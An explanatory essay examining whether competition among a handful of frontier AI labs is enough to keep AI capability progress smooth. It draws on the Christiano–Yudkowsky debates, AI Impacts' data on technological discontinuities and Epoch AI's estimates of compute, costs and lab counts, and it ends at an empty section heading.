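# Whether a handful of frontier AI labs is enough competition to rule out large jumps in AI capability

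## What does the argument from competition say about AI jumps?

People who study the future of AI disagree about whether the most powerful systems will come from a long run of modest improvements or whether there will be at least one sudden leap. An economic argument favors gradual progress. Better AI systems are worth money, so whenever an improvement comes within reach, some company will try to make it before its rivals do. By the time a very powerful system is possible, the argument goes, some company will already be selling a slightly weaker one. This reasoning seems most natural for an industry with many competitors, but the cost of training keeps all but a handful of organizations out of advanced AI.

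The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, who in 2018 was a researcher at OpenAI working on how to make AI systems do what people want. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) responded to people who expected a small group to make a breakthrough that would put it far ahead of everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent of them, commented on the essay passage by passage three years later, and the two then debated it in a long chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

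### Frontier, jump, lead and smoothing

The frontier is the best capability that any lab has reached at a given time, whether or not the public can use the model. A frontier lab is an organization that trains models at or near that level. Because companies choose when to release models, outsiders may see a sudden jump where the lab's own staff saw gradual progress. Christiano expected the usefulness of AI coding tools to rise smoothly, with "step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

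A jump is a rise in the frontier well above its earlier trend, and its size is most naturally measured in months or years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best score on some index of AI ability has risen by one point a month for three years and is now 100. On that trend, next month's best score would be 101. If a new model scores 102, the frontier is one month ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a jump. If the model scores 113, it is twelve points above the trend, and the frontier has jumped by a year.

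The research group AI Impacts measures breaks in technological trends this way. In machine chess, by the reckoning of AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the record ratings of 2007 showed a jump of a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about; the group had verified around five in all of technology. (It left out cases where a measure goes from zero to something, since the first scooter is infinitely many years of progress in scooters.)

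A lead is the time between one lab reaching a capability and the next lab reaching it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, a fictional company leads its rivals by three to nine months.

Smoothing happens when competition breaks what could have been one large advance into several small ones. If rivals had raised the index to 113 in steps of two or three points over the preceding year, it would have climbed more steeply during that year, with no unusually large jump in any single month.

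### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues in the essay that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, he adds, because it would produce almost as much economic growth and military power as the more intelligent one. Because it would be so valuable and easier to make, someone would build it first. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that slightly worse AIs had already changed.

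In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano appealed to history to support the claim that a worse version comes first. People built bad computers before fast ones, and weak, unreliable, expensive explosives before big ones. He thought this pattern was strongest where people are trying hard to improve something. The number of books in the world once shot up, but nobody had been trying to maximize it. He did not expect such leaps in measures people did work on, such as how quickly information travels. He named nuclear weapons as by far the strongest exception, but held that people usually overstate how abrupt they were, and that there were good reasons to expect a break there that do not apply to AI.

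The argument is sharpest when stated in terms of money. Christiano wrote that if an organization can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone six months earlier to raise $X/2 and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would collect six months of "absurd profits". He also gave a military version, in which the finished system would let its owner dominate everyone else. In that case, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a pretty large military advantage and used it to take the latecomer's things.

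Suppose, for illustration, that $X is $20 billion and that a lesser system could be built six months earlier for $10 billion. If the lesser system earns $3 billion a month until the better one displaces it, it brings in $18 billion, leaving a profit of $8 billion, which is a lot for investors to forgo. By the same reasoning, a $5 billion system should have come six months before the $10 billion one, and so on back to products already on sale. Capability should therefore rise in small steps, without large jumps.

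If the $10 billion system instead earns only $1 billion a month, it brings in $6 billion and loses $4 billion, so nobody builds it for profit. The next system anyone has reason to build is the $20 billion one, so the frontier jumps. The two cases have the same labs and budgets, and differ only in what the halfway system earns. The argument from competition depends on that system earning enough to cover its cost, which is an empirical question.

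### What has to be true

Competition rules out large jumps in AI capability only if someone sees the value of a partial version of the technology, someone has the money to build it, more than one organization is able to act, and the technology can be developed in small steps.

Competitors do not always see the value of an innovation as soon as it becomes possible. *Foom and doom 1*, a later essay on the same dispute, discusses a rebuttal in Christiano's style, that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. The essay concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs with extreme profit potential are rare, but it offers a few examples. One is the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which could have appeared many years earlier. Professional baseball has many competitors, and all of them overlooked it during that time.

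Christiano used the same premise to answer the standard counterexample from biology, which is that humans are vastly better at technology than chimpanzees and became so quickly on an evolutionary timescale. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could produce large gains that had long been available. AI companies do look for useful abilities, so they would find such gains early. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump overnight, but only because the firm had been oddly careless about profit. This reply gives a good reason why the chimpanzee case might not carry over to AI, but it leaves open whether companies know which abilities to look for.

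Computer Go had attracted little money before DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in the mid-2010s. Christiano attributed the jump to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had written the best programs. Even so, he estimated that the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. A field that investors already watch closely should offer fewer opportunities for such a jump.

The argument assumes that AI improves in small steps. Whether it does depends partly on nature, which no number of investors can change. Much of Yudkowsky's reply targeted this premise. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, which produces only a tiny fraction of the output just short of a chain reaction that it does just past it. If AI has a similar threshold, the $X/2 system may exist and still be worth far less than half as much as the $X system.

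### Where the number of competitors comes in

Christiano's own summary of the money argument includes the words "someone else can train a slightly worse AI". The argument depends heavily on that "someone else", but the $X/2 sentence does not specify how many others must be able to do this.

A lone lab would also have some reason to take small steps, because the halfway system earns profits whether or not a rival exists. But it has no reason to hurry. It can wait for the cost of training to fall, or skip a version that would only compete with its existing product. It can also fail to notice the opportunity, and then no one else is there to notice it. A second lab makes waiting risky, because it may collect the six months of profits instead. Each further lab adds another chance that somebody has both the idea and the funds. Rivals help only if they overlap, meaning that they are working on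 the same technical path at the same time. Without overlap, each lab's position is closer to a monopoly.

AI Impacts illustrates the effect of competition with a hypothetical case in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 meters per second, and today's guns reach only 100. Competing manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to produce a fast gun. When it arrived, bullet speed might well jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the new gun would be both much better and much more expensive. AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well the historical record supports it. On this account, competition smooths value for money more reliably than technical performance, so an index of raw AI ability could jump where a measure of economic return would not. The smoothing also depends on manufacturers competing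 with each other, because a single gunmaker would not need to spend close to the fast gun's full value and could wait until it was cheap to make.

More rivals can also weaken the incentive to build. If three labs at once build the $10 billion system from the earlier example and split its $18 billion in revenue evenly, each takes in $6 billion and loses $4 billion. Labs that foresee this may stay out, though one should still go ahead, since a single lab would make a profit. Christiano's two statements from 2018 are in tension here. The essay relies on absurd profits for whoever builds the partial version, but in the interview he said that early developers of human-level AI would probably get no tremendous windfall, because other systems would be almost as good. Both can be true if the profits are large compared with the cost of a training run and small compared with the world economy, but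 closer rivals still reduce the profits that are supposed to attract labs.

### A smooth frontier and a close race

People often draw two conclusions from this argument and treat them as one, although either can be true without the other. The first is that the frontier will not jump, and the second is that no single lab will get far ahead.

The frontier can jump without any lab gaining a lead, and a lab can gain a lead without the frontier jumping. If the index rises by a point a month and one lab makes every one of those gains while the next trails by three years, that lab has a commanding lead even though the frontier has never jumped. If a researcher instead publishes a trick worth twelve points and every lab adopts it within weeks, the frontier jumps by a year's worth of progress and no lab gains a lead.

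The $X/2 argument directly supports the first conclusion, since it gives someone a reason to build each intermediate system, but it provides little indication of who that would be. One lab could raise $X/2, collect the profits, and use them to pay for the $X system, so the profits that make small steps worthwhile would also help the leader stay ahead. The second conclusion also requires other labs to catch up quickly. Christiano believed something like this, and said in the interview that early developers would probably have little breathing room, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

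Fast progress can also turn an ordinary lead into a large gap in capability, even without a jump in the underlying trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single accelerating trend but still looks explosive to people living through it. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is of this kind. He defined it by world output, which would have to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. By "slow" he meant that perhaps two years might separate AI with very significant economic impact from AI that does literally everything. The consideration that made him most sympathetic to the other side was how far ahead a secretive developer could get. If AI systems advanced every three months by the equivalent of a doubling in an animal's brain size, a developer that kept its work quiet for nine months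 would be three doublings, or a factor of eight, ahead of what the world had last seen.

Christiano held both conclusions tentatively. In the 2018 interview, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a third that whoever develops advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to prevail over everyone else. He supposed that others might say two thirds. On the separate question of how fast AI would improve, he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three when the blogger Scott Alexander spoke to him for Astral Codex Ten. If progress is gradual, researchers and governments can watch weaker systems go wrong and try out remedies before the dangerous ones exist, whereas after a sudden jump the remedies have to work the first time. If one lab gets far enough ahead, it may decide alone how the world uses the technology, a decision that would be made through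 ordinary politics and markets if the race were close.

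## How many organizations can train at the frontier, and is the number falling?

Christiano's argument relies on "someone else" being able to build the slightly weaker system. In late 2026, about a dozen companies could pay to train a frontier model, five labs clearly have enough chips to do it, and two or three have models at or near the top. These numbers differ largely because of what a frontier model costs.

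### What a frontier model costs

The most commonly quoted cost is that of the final training run, the computation that produces the finished model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from the prices of chips, servers and networking. The estimate includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, because the owner can reuse the chips. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The study also found that, for models in the top ten for training compute (the computing power used in a run) at release, the cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

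Epoch AI, the research group where most of those authors worked, now reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs are growing faster, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the older rate gives about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027 and the newer one about $4.7 billion. Outsiders have had little data to check these extrapolations against since early 2025, because the frontier models are closed.

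The cost of entry is much higher than either figure. A newcomer has no chips to reuse, so it has to buy or rent them, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run. A lab also runs many experiments, some of which fail, before it knows what to train. The study assumed that development as a whole took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For the four models it examined most closely, researchers' and engineers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of development costs, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. These estimates exclude the cost of the data center building and of buying training data.

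Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other labs show the same pattern. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A follower can spend less than a lab that wants to be first because it can copy methods that have already worked instead of having to find them.

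A lab also needs a cluster, the linked chips on which it trains. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Renting avoids the up-front payment, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But cloud providers want long commitments, often five years. Anthropic's stock-market filing showed $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

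Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from $16.3 billion in 2025. Both companies' figures include compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Google's closest public figure is an expense line made up mostly of shared AI research, including staff. It was $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Meta and SpaceX do not report their frontier AI compute separately.

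### Who has the money, the chips and the models

The list of organizations that could pay for frontier training is the longest and the least certain. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already build data centers on the scale this requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have raised the money from investors and customers. Apple, Nvidia and the largest Chinese technology groups (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) could probably afford it too. A few governments could as well, though *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for most states. Several of these companies are not trying to build the best model. Oracle, for instance, rents computers to labs that are.

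Five labs stand out for the computing capacity they can use. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, based on company disclosures, accounts and studies of individual data centers. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Capacity in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
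| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank confidently. Google and Meta own far more chips than their labs use, so Epoch AI had to guess roughly how many go to advertising, recommendation systems and cloud customers.

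The gap between first and fifth is less than a factor of three, which is small in an industry growing this fast. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 386,000 to 1.74 million during 2025. If that growth was steady, OpenAI passed SpaceXAI's year-end level around April, so SpaceXAI was about eight months behind in chips.

Amazon and Microsoft might also belong in the table, but Epoch AI does not know how large their in-house efforts are. Chinese labs have far fewer chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

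Ranking labs by their best models gives a different order than ranking them by compute. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had ended 2025 with less compute than OpenAI and probably less than DeepMind. DeepMind is the strongest candidate for third place. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* described DeepMind as behind the top two in coding by AI agents but still competitive, and Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

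The number of labs near the top depends on how long a lag counts as near. By October 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. On tests of hacking ability, it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a lag of about half a year counts as near, at least one Chinese lab is near the top on these tests, despite its shortage of chips.

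### What share of the world's compute the leaders use

In its May article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but customers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11%. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and its share was 14%.

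The five richest developers together probably had less than half. The rest probably went to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommendation systems and image generators, among other uses. The newer September medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million under Epoch AI's reference assumption but 51% of the 12 million if chips take half a year to install.

Epoch AI also calculated how quickly the leaders could take up the rest of the world's compute. It assumed that the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20% of the total, and that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's had been doing, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year and reaches 84% after five years. A sixth year would take it above 100%, so growth at these rates has to stop before then.

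Everyone else would still have a lot of compute. After tripling five times, the world's AI compute would be 243 times its present size, so the remaining 16% would be almost 40 times today's total. Rivals could train models much larger than any that now exist, but they would still be far behind, because each leader, with 42% of the total, would have more than twice as much compute as all of them combined.

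Epoch AI calls the example naive, and there is good reason to doubt it would run its full course. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders would have to slow down, giving the labs behind them a chance to catch up.

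For now, the leading labs are still gaining ground. By November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

### How many training runs fit near the top

The size of the largest run also limits the number of competitors. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, point out that if one run uses half of all training compute in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5%, at most twenty can. In general, if the largest run uses a share *s* of the total, at most 1/*s* runs of that size are possible.

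In 2023, for example, the largest training run was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). All of that year's notable models together used about 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Gemini Ultra accounted for 37% of the total, and the total was enough for about 2.7 runs of its size. The largest run's share has ranged from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 10% for the largest model of 2024. More compute does not by itself make room for more competitors, because if every lab's compute doubles, the largest run doubles too.

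Kumar and Manning used this limit to forecast how many large models would be released by 2028. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and that small and large runs would divide that training compute as they had from 2017 to 2023. They tried values between 5% and 50% for the largest run's share, giving more weight to the low end because they expected more developers to reach the frontier. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals, but only xAI is among the five labs in the table above.

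Their median forecasts look very different depending on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the largest run.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| New models that year within a factor of about 3 of the largest run | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

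The top row is a running total and the other two are yearly counts. Converted to a yearly count, the top row still rises, from about 17 new models in 2026 to 34 in 2028, while the lower rows barely change. More and more organizations will be able to train a model as large as the biggest of early 2025, but the lower rows are the relevant ones for judging who can advance the frontier.

Even those rows overstate the competition, because they count models, and one lab may release several in a year. Fifteen models could come from just five labs. Some of the models are also well behind the largest. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year, so a run a tenth the size of the largest is about 17 months behind it, and a run a third the size is about eight months behind. The forecast is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35 for the number of models within a factor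 of 10 of the largest.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by another method. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but only 11 new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In alternative scenarios, that last figure ranged from 3 to 56. In the scenario with three, AI progress disappoints, investment levels off, and one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters. Spending since then suggests the number could also fall that low if investment keeps rising until only one or two labs can keep up.

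### Why the count keeps changing

Five labs with their own chips may not be five independent competitors, because one may rent chips to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that xAI had built near Memphis, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and a smaller number to the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month. At full price, the three deals bring SpaceX about $2.3 billion a month.

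SpaceXAI is still competing at the frontier. In mid-2026, before the Google deal began, it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use, well above its total at the end of 2025, and its parent, SpaceX, was adding more. But SpaceX now earns a large income from renting chips to two of SpaceXAI's rivals. If SpaceXAI's models sell poorly, SpaceX can rent out more chips, and the number of frontier labs could fall to four even if no data center closes.

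Other labs depend on each other in similar ways. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so trouble at one supplier could slow several labs at once.

The US government can also take a competitor's models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski say the department published no criteria for the action. On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for one of the models. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1.

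For 19 days, then, one leading lab's best models were off the public market. Frontier capability did not fall, because Anthropic still had the models. But the exemption for foreign employees suggests that an order of this kind can affect a lab's research as well as its sales. An executive order that same month set up a standing government review of frontier models before release, which could delay several American labs at once.

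In the autumn, two labs slowed down voluntarily. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after disappointing results in tests of whether the model behaved as intended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

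The two decisions affect competition differently. OpenAI had already trained the model it shelved, so its staff could still learn from it, but the public waited longer for the next release and may have seen a larger jump in capability when it came. Anthropic's next model does not exist yet, so the delay gives every other lab six more weeks to reach the same capability first.

### Consolidation or new entrants

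So far, the number of labs with frontier-scale chips has not fallen. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) named three main developers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceXAI now also have frontier-scale chips, though their models are not at the top of the capability rankings.

Vipra and Korinek nevertheless expected the top of the market to tend toward a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and they thought each additional user cost very little to serve. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a lab with 100 million customers has to recover $50 from each, while a lab with 10 million has to recover $500. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to make.

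The cost of training has risen much as they expected, but serving customers has not been cheap. Serving took half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a larger lab has to pay for many more chips, and its advantage over a smaller one is less than the example implies. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023, but it did not pull away, and Anthropic has since caught up.

The argument that the field is consolidating now rests more on revenue. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration is inherent to the technology as long as progress comes mainly from scale, because companies with more compute build better models, which bring in the money and data to build the next ones. Anthropic's growth fits this account. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion three months later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*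 that the company took in $17 billion in that quarter alone. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI expects this revenue gap to give the two leaders a growing share of the world's compute.

This logic applies less to Google and Meta, because they can pay for frontier models with advertising revenue. They can keep competing for years without leading, as long as their managements still want to. The number of labs is therefore less likely to fall to two than it would seem from the revenue figures alone.

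Some evidence also suggests that a new lab could still reach the frontier. xAI, founded in 2023, had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Labs that investors believe in can raise capital, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Roughly half or more of the world's AI compute was still outside the five labs at the end of 2025, and owners such as SpaceX are willing to rent theirs out.

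If the startup Reflection AI pays the same price per chip as Google, its $150 million a month rents about 46,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and under 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A richer entrant's main constraint would be time. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a company that broke ground in December 2026 would have one around the start of 2029. If training compute keeps growing 5 times a year, the largest runs will by then be almost 30 times their present size. Renting computing capacity at short notice is faster but expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, which helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

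## Does smooth progress need many competitors, or only heavy spending?

Five frontier labs is a worryingly small number if competition keeps progress smooth, but the number may hardly matter if heavy spending does, because the leading labs now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2021, they disagreed less about how much people would spend on AI than about whether they would spend it on the right things.

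### Jumps where people have spent little

In a September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that it is easier to improve things people have spent little money on than things they have spent a lot on. The first well-funded team in a neglected field can use many good ideas at once, whereas in a field with heavy spending, earlier teams have already used them. Yudkowsky brought up AI systems that start working only after somebody tells their builders about the right trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he thought it rarely happens to the best system in a field, because its builders have already used the easy tricks.

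In 2021 Christiano also estimated that spending on AI research and development was roughly $10 billion a year, and he guessed that it would reach something like trillions before the most dramatic effects of AI. When Yudkowsky asked why hundreds of billions would not be enough, Christiano agreed that pulling ahead is already hard at that level, "though could still happen".

Christiano did not say how many companies the money had to come from, so one company spending $300 billion would seem to meet his condition as well as thirty spending $10 billion each. He did care how fast spending rose. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. A sudden rise skips some of the scales at which a gradual one would give people time to try things.

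Christiano's main example of a skipped scale was AlphaGo, because a large lab had entered a field of individual programmers. He tried to measure the jump when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later. Differences in Go strength are measured in stones, the head start a weaker player needs for an even game. Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from running it on more hardware, so the gain was close to the old trend.

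The big jump came in 2017 with AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which the two men usually called AlphaZero. It gained about eight more stones. Christiano first granted that it was five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then recalculated using Elo, a rating scale on which programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress in five years and put it eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and a bit more because playing against itself inflates a program's rating, which left seven to nine years. He later raised his best guess to ten.

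Ten years is a large jump, and a week earlier Christiano had spoken of only "a few years". The revision is still consistent with his rule, because computer Go was a poorly funded field. But it makes the rule more important, since one well-funded entrant to a neglected field moved the frontier by about a decade.

### Money that goes somewhere else

Yudkowsky thought total spending was the wrong thing to measure. After the first chat, he wrote that advances very often come where investment was not "dense enough to guarantee overlap". The Wright brothers' airplane cost almost nothing compared with total spending on better ways to travel. Companies were already investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but that spending did nothing to smooth its arrival because no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips was trying to build a system just like it.

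Christiano replied that spending on "better software" had never been a reason to expect smooth progress in Go, because only spending on Go itself counted, and there was hardly any. He argued that advanced AI would be worth so much that people would invest in it directly. A jump like AlphaGo would then require them to neglect the problem altogether, not just look in slightly the wrong place while somebody else had a cleverer idea.

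Yudkowsky thought technology normally developed with people looking in slightly the wrong place. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a secret, something that people could find out but that few yet know. He argued that Christiano's picture rules out secrets about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. In that picture, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for the path to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. This would require several powerful organizations to know the path and how profitable it was, and to have started down it as soon as it became profitable. Yudkowsky accepted that some industries are like this and that AI might become one, but he did not see how anyone could know in advance that it would.

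He added that one company can get ahead even in such an industry. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, was ahead in 2021 although its rivals were competing to invest billions, and Intel had been ahead before that. Christiano answered that the prize for overtaking TSMC was tiny compared with the sums they were discussing for AI. He also argued that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much, because it had historically not sold many chips. He estimated that Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost, and predicted that this markup would not last once the market grew. The market has since grown enormously, and Nvidia still has its lead and very high profit margins.

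That is evidence against the idea that heavy spending quickly wears down a leader's advantage. It is much weaker evidence about whether capability jumps, since chips can improve steadily while the same company makes the best ones year after year.

Yudkowsky also doubted that adding competitors would make progress much smoother. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are far easier to enter, yet they were moving sharply that week over Evergrande, a Chinese property developer whose troubles he had read about several weeks before. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5% over a few days, after drifting down 2.5% in the preceding two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in prices more closely tied to Evergrande. I would not put much weight on the example either way, because even a perfectly efficient market moves abruptly when there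 is news.

### The airplane and the bomb

Christiano came to describe the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". He thought innovations usually begin small and turn into industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' airplane had to become much better before it mattered, and few people were working on airplanes because the early ones were worth so little. By the time airplanes were important, an industry was building them, and progress was gradual, as one expects of an industry.

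He found the atomic bomb harder to fit into his view, and placed it further toward the innovation end than almost anything else. In defense of his view, he noted that the bomb came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought that with a few more years and a few more tens of billions, the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, though not an insane one. The jump was smaller on that measure than in a comparison of one atomic bomb with one conventional bomb.

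But Christiano also mentioned that the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of munitions spending, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. Doubling the roughly 98% spent on other weapons would have produced more and better conventional explosives, but no intermediate steps toward a nuclear bomb.

### A test on Atari games

That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky could test their views against a new result. EfficientZero, a program from outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, simply falsified Christiano's view. DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own system, MuZero, on what he considered the most important path toward AGI, and outsiders seemed to have leaped past it.

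Christiano doubted that DeepMind had tried hard at learning from so few frames. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so another factor of four would not be unusual. It soon emerged that DeepMind had done much the same thing that year and was only then publishing it. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but noted that the factor of four was only an estimate and that even jerky progress looks smooth almost all the time. In a jerky world, he said, Christiano would win small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back larger ones every year or two.

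I find the DeepMind result the most useful part of this episode. Two groups had been pursuing the same path at the same time, and neither debater knew it. Outsiders who estimate overlap from published work will sometimes underestimate it.

Christiano also estimated how much earlier effort protects against large jumps. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt at this problem and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress. That is low for one project, but a field has many. If five projects each have an independent 15% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 56%.

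Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-changing AI would be in the mainstream, and Christiano said that something like it was. By mainstream he meant that more people would be working on it than were working on language models in 2021. He would see it as a serious challenge to his view if clever insights in uncrowded areas produced big AI applications. Yudkowsky suggested this could happen because work on factory robots, for example, is a different branch of AI from work on general intelligence. Investors could fund factory robots heavily for years because general intelligence research did not yet produce profitable robots. Christiano replied that even a mediocre general AI would be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research, so work on general intelligence would not stay underfunded for long.

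### Where does a field end?

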